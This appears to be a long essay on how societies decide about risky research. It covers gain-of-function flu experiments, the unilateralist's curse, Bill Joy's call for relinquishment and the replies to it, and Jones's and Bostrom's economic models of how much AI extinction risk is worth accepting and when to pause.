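But it isn't enough for an experiment's expected benefits to match its risks if the same money could fund something safer. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments drawn up after the Second World War. Under the code, an experiment that endangers life must offer a humanitarian benefit that justifies the risk and that no safer method can provide. Lipsitch and Galvani thought other research would improve surveillance and vaccines more, with far less danger. Supporters of the experiments often point out that basic science has unforeseen benefits, but this is equally true of the research that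 would replace the experiments.

This objection seems right about vaccines and surveillance. It is weaker when the question is whether a particular virus can become contagious, because sometimes the dangerous experiment is the only way to find out. Rozell did not expect any calculation to settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed even about what counted as evidence and how to value knowledge for its own sake. As a compromise, he proposed redesigning experiments so that they never create the dangerous virus. Kawaoka himself had agreed that weaker viruses would be adequate for some of the work.

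### The unilateralist's curse

If the experiments were a mistake, they could easily have happened even if most of the scientists able to do them had judged correctly. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why with a simple model.

In a hypothetical case, five scientists could each do the same risky experiment. All care only about the common good, and each goes ahead if the experiment looks worthwhile. Its true value is −1, so nobody should do it, but each scientist sees only an estimate, equal to the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.

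A scientist mistakenly goes ahead if the error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%. So there is a 58% chance that somebody does the experiment, although each scientist is right 84% of the time. With ten scientists, the chance is 82%. The most optimistic scientist effectively decides for the whole group, even if nobody is selfish or reckless.

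Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They offer several ways to follow it, which the table applies to the same five scientists, and also to an experiment that is truly worth +1 and should go ahead.

| Rule | Chance that a bad experiment (−1) happens | Chance that a good experiment (+1) happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
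| Each scientist acts on their own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One scientist decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only if their estimate is above +1 | 11% | 97% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The group averages its estimates | 1% | 99% |

Pooling the estimates works best, but the scientists may not know who else could do the experiment, sharing the details may itself be dangerous, and they may still disagree after sharing everything. In these cases, Bostrom and colleagues want them to defer to the group, by following existing laws and customs or by holding a vote. Someone who defers can still think the group is wrong ("comply in action, defy in thought"). If no vote is possible, each scientist can imagine how one would turn out, or require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues cite the moratorium before Asilomar as one example of a group deciding together.

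Real scientists are less independent than those in the model. Flu researchers read the same papers and often share hopes for their field, so they tend to err in the same direction. These shared errors weaken the curse, because five people who make the same mistake are no more dangerous than one, but they weaken voting and averaging just as much.

### When the minority is right

Deferring to the group can also suppress a minority that is right. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed the leak, so a vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. In both versions they concede that following it throughout history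 might have done more harm than good. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its case against them mainly on this concession.

They reply that people may remember the brave dissenters and forget those who did damage, such as the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. They also suggest that the curse was a useful counterweight when societies were very hostile to dissent, but that modern science, which rewards people for being first, may no longer need it.

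Galileo's case also differs from a virologist's because a mistaken theory of the planets does little harm and other astronomers can correct it, whereas nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread. That seems a good reason to follow the principle for experiments that could cause a pandemic but ignore it for most other scientific disagreements. A dissenter who defers on the experiment can still publish the argument for doing it and try to win the next vote.

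The result also depends heavily on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among the people able to do something leaves out those who thought it was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability. This applies well to flu research, where the researchers who ended the voluntary pause in 2013 were largely the people who wanted to do the experiments. A vote among them would almost certainly have gone the same way. A vote of all infectious-disease experts might have gone differently, and the public, who would bear most of the risk, had no vote.

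### The executive order and the 2026 ban

The US government has since taken much of the decision away from researchers. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to halt dangerous gain-of-function research and write stricter rules. At the signing, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, rejected the main argument for the research, saying that the work "does not protect us from pandemics". In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for the new rules had passed and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

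The rules finally appeared in July 2026, in the same policy that bans funding for mirror organisms. Earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens. The new policy instead applies to research based on its possible consequences, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists increased transmissibility and altered host range among the seven outcomes the policy covers, so the 2011 experiments would almost certainly not qualify for federal money today. According to 虎嗅网, anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

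Even Lipsitch, who had long argued for tighter control, thought the policy so uncertain that it could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. In September 2026, 40 projects that the government had halted the year before were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had 120 days, until November, to publish detailed instructions.

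The policy might also create the opposite of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues note that if any one of several people can block a project, good projects are blocked too often. The U.S. Government now requires researchers, their institutions and the funding agency each to confirm that a study is not in a banned category, and an independent body reviews potentially dangerous work. If four reviewers each had a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a good study, and made their mistakes independently, they would block about half of all good studies. The policy's vague wording matters because reviewers with clear definitions should make fewer of these mistakes.

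The ban also leaves the original problem in place between countries. Fouchier works in the Netherlands, and in 2015 he reported funding from both the European Union and the United States. Any government that judges such experiments worthwhile can still fund them, and an escaped virus would not stay within that country's borders.

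## Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies, and the replies

The flu researchers and their critics argued about one kind of experiment, but the philosopher Hans Jonas had proposed a general rule for any technology that might end humanity. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, he held that nobody may ever make humanity's existence "a stake in the hazards of action". Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, describes the book as the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy asked his own industry to accept a restriction almost as strict.

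### Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity

Older moral theories did not need this rule because nobody then had the power to destroy humanity. Modern technology supplied that power, and Jonas thought it was growing faster than people's ability to foresee the results. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) had already argued that people therefore had a moral duty to learn as much as possible about the consequences. He expected this knowledge to fall short, so he wanted people to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", even when the hopes were as well founded as the fears.

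Jonas's main argument is that we may not stake everything other people have merely to improve things, though he accepted that almost every action puts their interests at some risk. A statesman may take such a gamble in a war to save the nation from destruction, but not to make it richer or more glorious, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Most new technology promises only improvement, so it can't justify risking everyone's survival. Jonas also thought humanity couldn't consent to the gamble, because although an individual might have a right to commit suicide, humanity has none.

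He also thought that fear of well-grounded possibilities, not of fantasies, helps people find out what they value, since they recognise what they don't want sooner than what they do. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* discusses his view that people make prophecies of doom to stop them from coming true, and that it is therefore unfair to mock the prophet afterwards because nothing happened.

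Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, defends the rule on grounds that even a consequentialist could accept. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient's moderate acne with either of two drugs. One will relieve it. The other has a 90% chance of clearing it up and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug will probably turn out better, yet no sensible doctor would prescribe it. Rendall would rule out apocalyptic gambles altogether, instead of calculating the harms and benefits each time, so that nobody takes them lightly.

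The rule's scope is hard to settle. Jonas counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats, and he wanted to protect the "essence" of humanity as well as its survival. A rule that broad would forbid a great deal. Rendall would limit it to a few dangers with a well-understood mechanism, such as nuclear war. The rule also gives no clear answer if refusing a technology endangers humanity too. Someone who believes that only superintelligence could stop an engineered plague from killing everyone can claim the statesman's exception. So the rule is most convincing where humanity can safely do without the technology, and people will often disagree about whether it can.

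Jonas also worried about enforcement. He wondered whether only a benign tyranny could make people consume less, and whether its rulers might have to deceive them for their own good. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings, meant to frighten readers into changing voluntarily while they still could. Other scholars have taken them more literally. The suspicion that serious restraint requires a tyrant came up again in the replies to Joy.

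### What Joy wanted to give up

Joy co-founded Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and was its chief scientist. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about people merging with machines. One passage described how people might come to depend on machines so completely that they could not switch them off. After reading it, Joy found that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had gravely injured one of Joy's friends with a bomb. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

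Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were in one respect more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The engineer Eric Drexler had warned in the 1980s that tiny artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a danger that became known as "gray goo".

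Joy gave several other reasons why the nuclear precedent was too comforting. Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large facilities, but he expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, so small groups would be able to cause mass destruction. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing these technologies for profit, so nobody could neatly separate the military work from the commercial. There might also be no large, obvious last step, like the Trinity test, to warn people that the technology was about to work.

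Joy rejected the idea of building defences against each danger. Drexler had proposed a sort of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines, and Joy feared it might attack the biosphere itself. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by no longer seeking some kinds of knowledge.

Joy modelled his proposal on the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. The United States had concluded that such weapons took enormous effort to invent but others could then copy them easily, so inventing them would only create new threats to itself. To check that people had given up the new technologies, Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would need new protection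 for their trade secrets, and everyone would lose some privacy. Scientists and engineers would also adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations "even at high personal cost".

The proposal was weakest on verification. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system that the proposal could copy, and the Soviet Union had violated it on a huge scale. Joy noted that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes more difficult to tell from legitimate work, which is a strong reason to ban specific products rather than kinds of knowledge. He never said exactly which knowledge he wanted people to give up. He approved of rice engineered to contain vitamin A, and his main worry about genetic engineering was an artificial plague, so he may have wanted to ban less than his critics assumed.

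### Kurzweil's case for narrow bans

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought them impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that engineers should not build machines able to replicate in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which a replicator has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, whose operators could refuse to send them.

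Kurzweil thought it hopeless to give up a whole field. Nanotechnology was the result of hundreds of separate projects to make things smaller, and the same research that might cure cancer might also help a terrorist build a pathogen. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told Congress that stopping nanotechnology would mean giving up practically all technology, which would require a "totalitarian scenario". He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. *Open the Future*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, likewise argues that a ban would leave the work to secretive governments, corporations and groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult.

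This argument is persuasive against a ban on nanotechnology or genetics as a whole, but less so against a ban on something narrower that still matters a great deal, such as mirror bacteria. Biologists have so far avoided making these without a police state to stop them. Forbidden work is also harder to do in secret. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet it failed to kill anyone with anthrax or botulinum toxin, although it did kill people with nerve gas. The Soviet programme is much better evidence for Kurzweil's view, but it had the support of a superpower.

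Kurzweil expected defences to keep up with the dangers, as they had with computer viruses. He thought the harm from those viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks, and that people would fight the new replicators harder if they were deadlier. But programmers learned to stop viruses by trial and error, which is no use against an attack that kills everyone. In 2003 Kurzweil himself pointed out another difference, that bioterrorists don't need the regulatory approval that new medicines do.

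By 2005 the two men had found a case they agreed on. The US government had published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and in *A recipe for destruction* Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called this "extremely foolish". They wanted international agreements among scientists to limit such publications, and a large programme to develop defences against new viruses. Six years later, the dispute over the ferret experiments began with a similar question about whether to publish.

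### The cost of progress forgone

The philosopher Max More objected to relinquishment on moral and practical grounds. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he gave a worldwide agreement practically no chance of success, and argued that a partial one would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred". He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which belief in God looks like an obvious bet because believers are assumed to give up very little. More thought relinquishment would sacrifice a great deal, because billions of people were suffering from illnesses that the technology might cure. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". He would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found mere survival inadequate.

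More developed this into an alternative to the precautionary principle. His 2005 version, *The Proactionary Principle*, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Decision makers must count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and consider restrictions only where a harm is both severe and significantly probable. They should also set a date for reviewing each decision. Econlib (2007) praised the principle for taking opportunity cost seriously, since the progress that a restriction prevents is a real but unseen loss. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* gives a tougher version, "No pain, no gain", in which some harm may be unavoidable on the way to a better world.

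More was right that precaution has victims. His principle works well for crops or chemicals, where people can repair much of the damage, but badly for extinction. Suppose one threat will certainly kill 600,000 people and another has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion. The second has an expected toll of 80 million, over 130 times higher, but More's rule of prioritising proven threats favours dealing with the other one. Under his principle, people should also give irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and discount harms to which they can adapt. Nobody can adapt to extinction, so these parts of the principle support Joy.

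Later accelerationists dropped most of More's qualifications. Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, see faster technological progress as good and more or less unstoppable. One of its founding texts says the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life, so its supporters might not regard machines replacing humans as a catastrophe. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which declares that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, "a form of murder". It lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the slogans of a campaign against technology.

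If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it would probably lead to more deaths, but the manifesto doesn't include the calculation needed to judge whether preventing them could justify a risk of extinction. Calling those deaths "murder" doesn't help, because most people think it worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and anyone who rejects that distinction has to apply the same standard to deaths caused by releasing a technology too early.

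### Will whatever can be built be built?

Many replies to Joy depended on the claim that nobody could stop these technologies. Nick Bostrom gave a careful version of this claim, the technological completion conjecture, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggested that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not specify when or in what order people will obtain these capabilities, or who will obtain them first. It is therefore compatible with delays of a century, and people who use it to argue against a ten-year halt are claiming much more than it implies.

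History gives little support to the stronger claim. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby. The United States spent about 20 years studying how to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions, then gave up in 1977. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built a few and dismantled them, and Sweden gave up its programme before it had any.

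Some of these cases required little restraint, because there was little demand for cloned babies and digging with nuclear bombs was a poor idea commercially. Restraint can also fail because of one person, as it did in 2018 when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. The limited spread of nuclear weapons is the best evidence that restraint can work, because many governments had strong reasons to want them. But those limits relied on alliances, inspections and scarce materials, and Joy had warned that his three technologies would not need scarce materials.

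He was partly wrong about that in the case of AI. Training a frontier model takes advanced chips and enormous data centres, which governments could monitor more easily than a biology laboratory. Once trained, though, the model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. AI also promises far more profit than anything on this list, and Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential. That is a good reason to doubt that a permanent ban would work, but a weaker reason to doubt a delay, particularly when the people who call AI unstoppable are also building it.

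Joy's own forecast about nanotechnology should make both sides cautious. He expected a breakthrough within 20 years that would lead to general-purpose "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, but nobody has made one. Restraint had little to do with this. Some leading chemists doubted that assemblers could work, and most of the research money went into new materials. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague also argued that molecular factories would not need free-living replicators, so engineers could give up the most dangerous design with almost no loss.

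### Changing the order of arrival

Even if most technologies will arrive eventually, people can still try to influence which come first. In 2002 Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that protect against them. In an invented example, a new technology carries a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives before a defence and 1% if it arrives afterwards. If the defence has a 50% chance of coming first, the total risk is 5.5%. Raising that chance to 80% cuts the total risk to 2.8% without anyone having to give up either technology.

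In late 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a version of this in answer to Andreessen. He called it d/acc, with the "d" standing mainly for "defensive". Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks AI calls for unusual care. He wants to accelerate technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. He prefers those that don't require a powerful central authority, which also avoids much of the worry about tyranny.

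Joy, Kurzweil and More could all have supported faster work on defences, though Joy doubted that they would be ready in time. But a project meant for defence can also create danger. The scientists who published the 1918 genome and the virologists who altered bird flu both said they were helping to prevent pandemics. Defences against human attackers may also be of little use against a superintelligence, and building them faster does not delay the danger. Buterin seems to have recognised this. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. This would amount to a moratorium, so even a defensive accelerationist may need to have one prepared.

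### What advocates owe the public

The people promoting a technology usually know the most about it and have the most to gain from it. The public relies partly on their word when deciding whether to accept the risk, so promoters owe the public at least the candour that a surgeon owes a patient. An advocate who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should not call it science fiction in public, or mention it only when it makes the product sound impressive.

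Omissions can also mislead people. Kurzweil openly discussed the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology in *The Singularity Is Near*. But Hibbard's *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005) complained that the book did not adequately address the dangers of AI, the technology for which Kurzweil was the leading advocate.

Financial interests are easier to disclose. The House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) introduced Kurzweil as the head of his own technology company, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI. Listeners need to know both facts to judge how far to rely on claims they can't check, though neither fact refutes the arguments. Under More's principle, forecasters should also disclose their methods, consult disinterested experts and have someone argue the opposite case. Few accelerationist manifestos would meet these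 requirements.

The same duties apply to people who call for restraint. They can gain attention and funding by raising alarm, and established companies can profit from rules that keep out competitors. Joy reported as fact that the Manhattan Project had calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, though the figure has very little support. Deceiving the public, which Jonas thought rulers might have to do, would be worse, because people who discovered the lie would have good reason to ignore the next warning, even if it was true.

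Candour alone doesn't give the public a say. At the 2003 hearing, the political theorist Langdon Winner proposed panels of ordinary citizens to help assess nanotechnology. He recalled being the only witness to question the basic case for funding it ahead of other national needs (Winner, 2003).

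## Two calculations of how much extinction risk to accept

More and Andreessen argued that holding back technology causes deaths, but neither calculated how much extinction risk would be justified to prevent them. Two academics have since published calculations for AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed the risk mainly against higher living standards, and Nick Bostrom weighed it against the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. The highest risk they found acceptable ranges from zero to near-certain extinction, depending on assumptions that are largely ethical, though they look technical.

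### Jones's rule for when to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that makes everyone richer for as long as it runs, but might kill everyone. In the main example, it raises consumption (what an average person spends in a year) by 10% annually, about five times the usual American growth rate. Each year it runs, there is a 1% chance of extinction, and society has to decide how long to let it run.

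Jones measured the gain and the loss in the same unit, a year's consumption. Running the AI for one more year makes everyone 10% richer from then on, so the gain is 0.1 of a year's consumption in every later year. The possible loss is life, which economists typically value at about $250,000 a year for an American. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption, and a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. The gain is larger, so the AI should keep running.

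In general, let g be the growth rate, δ the annual risk, and v(c) the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption c. Another year is worthwhile as long as g is greater than δ × v(c), so the AI should run until

v(c) = g/δ

Calculus gives the same rule. The chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT), and consumption after T years is c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is consumption today. If u is the utility, or well-being, from consumption, expected utility is proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)). Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives u(c)/(u′(c) × c) = g/δ, and the left-hand side is v(c). Population size and the length of the future multiply the gain and the loss equally, so they cancel out. Future generations make no difference here because they would inherit the higher living standards as well as the risk.

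With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the AI should run until the value of a year of life rises from six years' consumption to ten. This value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to a life that is already comfortable. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| | Rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk, at 1% a year | Total extinction risk, at 2% a year |
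| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | None |
| γ = 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% | None |
| γ = 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% | None |

With log utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the annual risk is 2%, however, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should switch the AI off at once whatever their γ. The threshold is an annual risk of about 1.7%, which is g (10%) divided by the current value of a year of life (six).

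Jones admits that the two risk figures are "completely made up", which seems like a serious weakness because the answer jumps from 33% to zero between them. But the cautious results depend less on these figures. With γ = 2, the total risk allowed by the rule never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and annual risk, because although people would run a safer AI for longer, the extra years would soon add little to their well-being. With log utility, the total can approach 63%. The choice of γ therefore matters at least as much as the guess about annual risk.

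### Why wealth justifies so little risk

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, but with γ = 2 well-being has a ceiling. If death counts as 0 and life at today's average American consumption counts as 6, then life with infinite wealth counts as only 7. Gambling on AI means risking 6 to gain at most 1, which is worth doing only if the chance of death is below one in seven, or about 14%. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) explained the diminishing returns by saying that we don't need "a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone".

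Even 14% is too high, because people would get richer without AI. A more detailed version of the model accounts for this by assuming ordinary growth of 2% a year, and it places the whole extinction risk at the moment society adopts the AI. With γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% for an AI that raises growth to 10%, and 7.1% for one that makes everyone infinitely rich overnight. With log utility (γ = 1), infinite wealth overnight would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1. A higher γ seems the better choice here, since few people would bet their lives at terrible odds for any amount of money.

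The model also suggests that rich people should accept less risk from AI than poor people. If γ = 2 and the annual risk is 2%, an average American should refuse the AI. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, so they should run the AI for about five years and accept a total risk of about 10%. Someone who consumes twice the average should refuse even at an annual risk of 1%. Yet the people building AI are mostly rich and seem keen to go ahead, and Jones asks in his slides whether entrepreneurs are simply not very risk averse.

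### Longer lives reverse the caution

An AI that could raise growth to 10% would probably improve medicine too. Jones therefore considered an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk worth accepting.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
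| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra wealth, but not of extra years of life. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units", because dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equally bad for the person who dies. Most of the increase in acceptable risk comes from the lower death rate. The model discounts the future by 1% a year, and a 1% annual death rate brings the total to 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. In the model, this justifies a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody gets any richer.

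Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the limit on acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ = 2 and infinite wealth, the limit falls from 7% to 3% if people live no longer than before, since more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives.

That 91% depends on the choice being between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If people could wait until AI was safer, later generations would still get the longer lives, and the argument for accepting such a high risk would fail. Jones lists delay and safety research among the things the model leaves out. In Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), he said that his results were neither predictions nor prescriptions.

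*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and estimates how much reducing the danger is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even with no weight on future generations, so even a selfish person who wants the benefits of AI has good reason to pay for safety first. The exceptions were mainly cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

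### Bostrom's surgery analogy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives the most weight to the longer lives that superintelligence might make possible. He compares building it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during surgery but will certainly die without treatment. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI often use. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and superintelligence might cure both.

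The paper takes a person-affecting view, so it counts only people alive now. Bostrom assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if

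(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. At exactly 97%, the average person can expect 42 more years instead of 40.

The general limit also allows for changes in the quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, the risk must be below

1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If superintelligence raises life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years and life gets no better, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also becomes twice as good, the limit rises to 67%.

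The 33% figure shows that the argument doesn't depend entirely on people living for centuries. But this simple version compares launching immediately with never launching, and a sensible decision-maker would also consider whether launching later would be safer.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk over time. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year lowers it by five percentage points, which is worth 70 years of expected life (0.05 × 1,400). But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing an expected 700 years, a loss of 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each further year of safety work achieves less, and anyone who dies before launch loses more expected life. When the risk reaches about 19%, the gain and the loss are both about 28 years, and launching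 becomes better than waiting.

In symbols, if r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The table applies this formula to several starting risks.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
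| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Waits tend to be longest when safety work makes moderate progress. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying. The slow case is the most disturbing. People should then launch at once despite a 50% chance of extinction, because nobody is getting much better at preventing it.

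These results change substantially if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom's medium discount rate is 3%, so a year of life counts for 3% less with each year it lies ahead. Adding this rate to the formula's denominator, m₀ + r, makes the limit stricter. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from 9 to 11 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, the wait rises from zero to 29 years. The same discount rate lowers the 97% limit to about 44%, because 1,400 years of life then count as only 33 and 40 years as 18. The 97% figure alone is therefore a misleading guide to how much risk the argument supports.

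By contrast, if life after superintelligence is twice as good, the wait falls from 11 years to about 7. However good life becomes, though, people in this example should not launch until the risk is below about 34%, because a better future also makes surviving the launch more important. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

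Bostrom also allows for extra years being worth less to someone who already expects a long life. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom finds that adjusting for this, using a typical estimate from health economics, lengthens the waits somewhat but doesn't change the overall pattern.

The biggest difference between Bostrom and Jones is that Jones, with γ = 2, limits how much wealth can improve a life, while Bostrom's main models put no similar limit on the value of living longer. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 adds little, and accepts that it would justify much longer waits. He rejects it, arguing that people who find extreme old age unappealing are probably thinking of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged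 80 or more, in which over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it is little help in estimating the value of a thousandth year.

### Move fast, then pause

Safety work may not progress at a constant rate. Until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems are solved.

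Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years after the system is ready but before deploying it widely. In many scenarios the plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", also involves speeding up the earlier stage to reach the productive period sooner.

In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and have to run tests, which can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but not a 10% risk from a 20% one. Developers then do better to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing than to set a fixed launch date. This approach helps only if they are willing to act on bad results.

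Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so people see no point in it and refuse to pause again when it matters. It might push the work into secret military programmes, or become permanent. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ends. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He also sees a place for a short agreement between the United States and China to stop large training runs, with inspectors checking that the data centres are idle.

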